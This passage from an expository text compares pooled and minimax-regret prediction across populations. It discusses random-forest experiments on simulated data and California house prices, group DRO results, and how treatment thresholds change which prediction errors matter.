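- As the coefficients moved away, the worst-case regrets of pooling and maximin gain rose considerably. No centre has more than 3% of the patients, so the pooled predictor hardly responds to a change in one of them.
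- As the noise grew, the worst-case regret of minimax risk rose much faster than that of the other methods.

Minimax regret did at least as well as the other methods throughout. The results on the altered data confirm the theory's prediction for one very unusual centre, but the original data show no need for this protection.

### Forests on identical populations and on house prices

Freni and colleagues tested how much protecting against the worst case increases error when the populations do not differ. They drew five populations from the same distribution and compared an ordinary forest with one whose leaf values they had reset to minimise the largest error across the populations. The two had almost the same largest error on new data at every sample size. Combining separately fitted forests did worse, since each forest saw only a fifth of the data, and a group DRO neural network did worst.

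The reset forest loses so little because its leaves still come from the pooled data. Much of the loss from protecting against the worst case therefore comes from fitting the populations separately, and can be avoided. This result applies to five populations of equal size and equal noise. A very small population could distort the leaf values more.

These simulations used raw error for both training and evaluation. Freni and colleagues repeated their simulations with differing populations, using regret for both instead. The regret-trained forest always beat the ordinary one when the covariate distributions also differed, but when the populations had the same covariate distribution, it did so only with five or more populations.

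For their test on real data, Freni and colleagues used house values in 20,640 small areas of California from the 1990 census, with six covariates such as median income and the age of the houses. They treated the 25 largest counties as the populations and divided them into five groups of neighbours. They then trained on 20 counties, predicted the other five, and recorded the largest mean squared error among those five.

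| Counties left out | Ordinary forest | Trained on largest raw error | Trained on largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 |
| Group II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 |
| Group III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 |
| Group IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 |
| Group V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 |

The forest trained on raw error beat the ordinary forest in four of the five groups, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them. The improvement was 23% in group III and between 3% and 7% in the other three, but in group II its error was 24% higher than the ordinary forest's. The forest trained on regret won only in group II, and its largest error, averaged over the five groups, was 9% above the ordinary forest's.

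The table measures raw error, but subtracting the baselines should not change the ranking much, because a forest trained and tested within one county has a fairly similar error in every county. Poor estimates of the baselines may better explain the result. Freni and colleagues describe estimating each baseline from a model's errors on its own training data, which biases the estimate downward, as discussed earlier. Whatever the reason, these data give little support to minimax regret in particular.

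Freni and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of five test counties. The forest trained on raw error had the lower maximum error in 126 of them, or 63%. They report a p-value of 0.0001, but this treats the 200 sets as independent, although they all come from the same 25 counties. Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo are hard to predict from almost any other county, and about half of all possible test sets contain at least one of them. A few counties may therefore determine the outcome of many of the comparisons. The results don't show how the average error compared, which is the error that pooling aims to keep low.

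### Other evidence on shifted data

Few such counts exist for natural shifts. Most recent experiments construct the shift and usually measure accuracy in the worst group, a form of raw error.

Worst-case training can be far more accurate than pooled training in the worst group when the training and test data differ greatly. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) uses the Adult data, a standard set of US census records for predicting income. The training data was deliberately balanced to have equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the original mix. Accuracy in the worst group was below 10% with pooled training and 56% with group DRO, a worst-case method.

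The benefit also depends on having the right groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests this on large pretrained models for tabular data. Across five benchmarks, group DRO averaged 71.8% worst-group accuracy, while a newer worst-case method averaged 73.7% with the true groups and 72.6% with groups estimated from the data. Using estimated groups lowered accuracy more in one transfer between data sources, possibly because they didn't match the groups in the test.

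Protecting against a change in the populations' shares doesn't protect against a change within a population. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several methods that aim for high accuracy in the worst group. One was slightly ahead on the original data, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the smallest group's distribution shifted. The standard test sets may therefore make such methods look more robust than they are.

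In the microcredit test described earlier, pooling did better only on artificial targets close to the original data, which fits the break-even calculation. Together, the tests show that worst-case training helps when populations differ a lot and the target is far from the training mix. They don't establish that natural shifts usually meet these conditions.

### When a treatment decision follows

Predictions often guide the choice of treatment, and then an error matters only if it changes that choice. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study doctors who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively, for instance by removing a tumour that may be malignant. Aggressive treatment is better if the probability of disease, $p$, is above a threshold $t$, which depends on the harm from treatment and from untreated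 disease.

Suppose treatment always removes the disease, and an untreated patient's welfare is 1 if healthy and 0 if ill. The wrong decision then reduces expected welfare by $|p - t|$. If the forecast $q$ is on the same side of the threshold $t$ as $p$, the loss is zero, however inaccurate the forecast.

An American guideline, for example, recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. A forecast of 3% for a woman whose true risk is 6% leads to the right advice, while a forecast of 1.5% for a woman whose true risk is 2% leads to the wrong advice, even though the error is much smaller.

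The choice between pooling and minimax regret doesn't affect treatment when both forecasts fall on the same side of the treatment threshold. Suppose the disease has probability 0.1 at a hospital with 90% of the patients and 0.5 at a hospital with the other 10%, and the patients are otherwise alike. The pooled forecast is 0.14, and the minimax-regret forecast under squared loss is 0.30. If the threshold is below 0.14 or above 0.30, both forecasts lead to the same treatment for everyone.

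At a threshold of 0.2, the two forecasts lead to different treatments. With the pooled forecast, doctors watch everyone, which loses nothing at the first hospital and 0.3 per patient at the second. With the minimax-regret forecast, they treat everyone, which loses 0.1 per patient at the first hospital and nothing at the second. Treating everyone has the smaller worst loss, 0.1 against 0.3, but the larger average loss, 0.09 against 0.03. The average and the worst case conflict as before, but now only for patients whose two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

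When all patients are of one kind and must receive the same treatment, minimising the worst-case decision regret means treating them if the midpoint of the lowest and highest possible probabilities is above the threshold. That midpoint is also the minimax-regret forecast under squared loss, but the log-loss forecast can differ from it. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the log-loss forecast was 0.715 and the midpoint is 0.70, so they lead to different decisions for thresholds between those values. With several kinds of patient, treating some kinds and watching others can reduce the worst loss further, as in the earlier example with seven kinds.

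Squared prediction regret is still useful when nobody knows the threshold. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss from using $q$ when the truth is $p$ is

$$\left|\int_p^q |t - p|\, dt\right| = \frac{(q-p)^2}{2},$$

which is half the squared error. A predictor that many doctors will use for many different decisions can therefore reasonably aim for low squared regret. A known threshold calls for decision regret instead, since errors far from the threshold don't matter. Even then, low prediction regret gives some protection. A forecast on the wrong side of the threshold is at least as far from $p$ as the threshold is, so the average decision loss in a population is at most the square root of its squared regret. A regret of 0.04 limits the loss to 0.2.

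Dominitz and Manski show that, with a correct model and unlimited data, a researcher can separate prediction from decision by publishing the probabilities and leaving each doctor to apply the right threshold. This separation fails when the model is wrong. If patients with the same covariates have different risks in different hospitals, a shared predictor must be wrong in at least one hospital. Choosing the predictor and the threshold together can then help.

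They examined this with a covariate that takes four values, computing the worst regret over 194,481 combinations of disease probabilities. Models that were too simple did badly when any combination was possible. But when the probability of disease could not fall as the covariate increased, well-chosen thresholds often brought their worst regret close to zero.

A bad threshold can also undo the benefit of good predictions. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common, and the right threshold is 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. With perfect probabilities but a single threshold of 0.5 for both, the worst-case regret is 0.3. Treating every patient of the first kind and watching every patient of the second, regardless of their probabilities, reduces it to 0.2.
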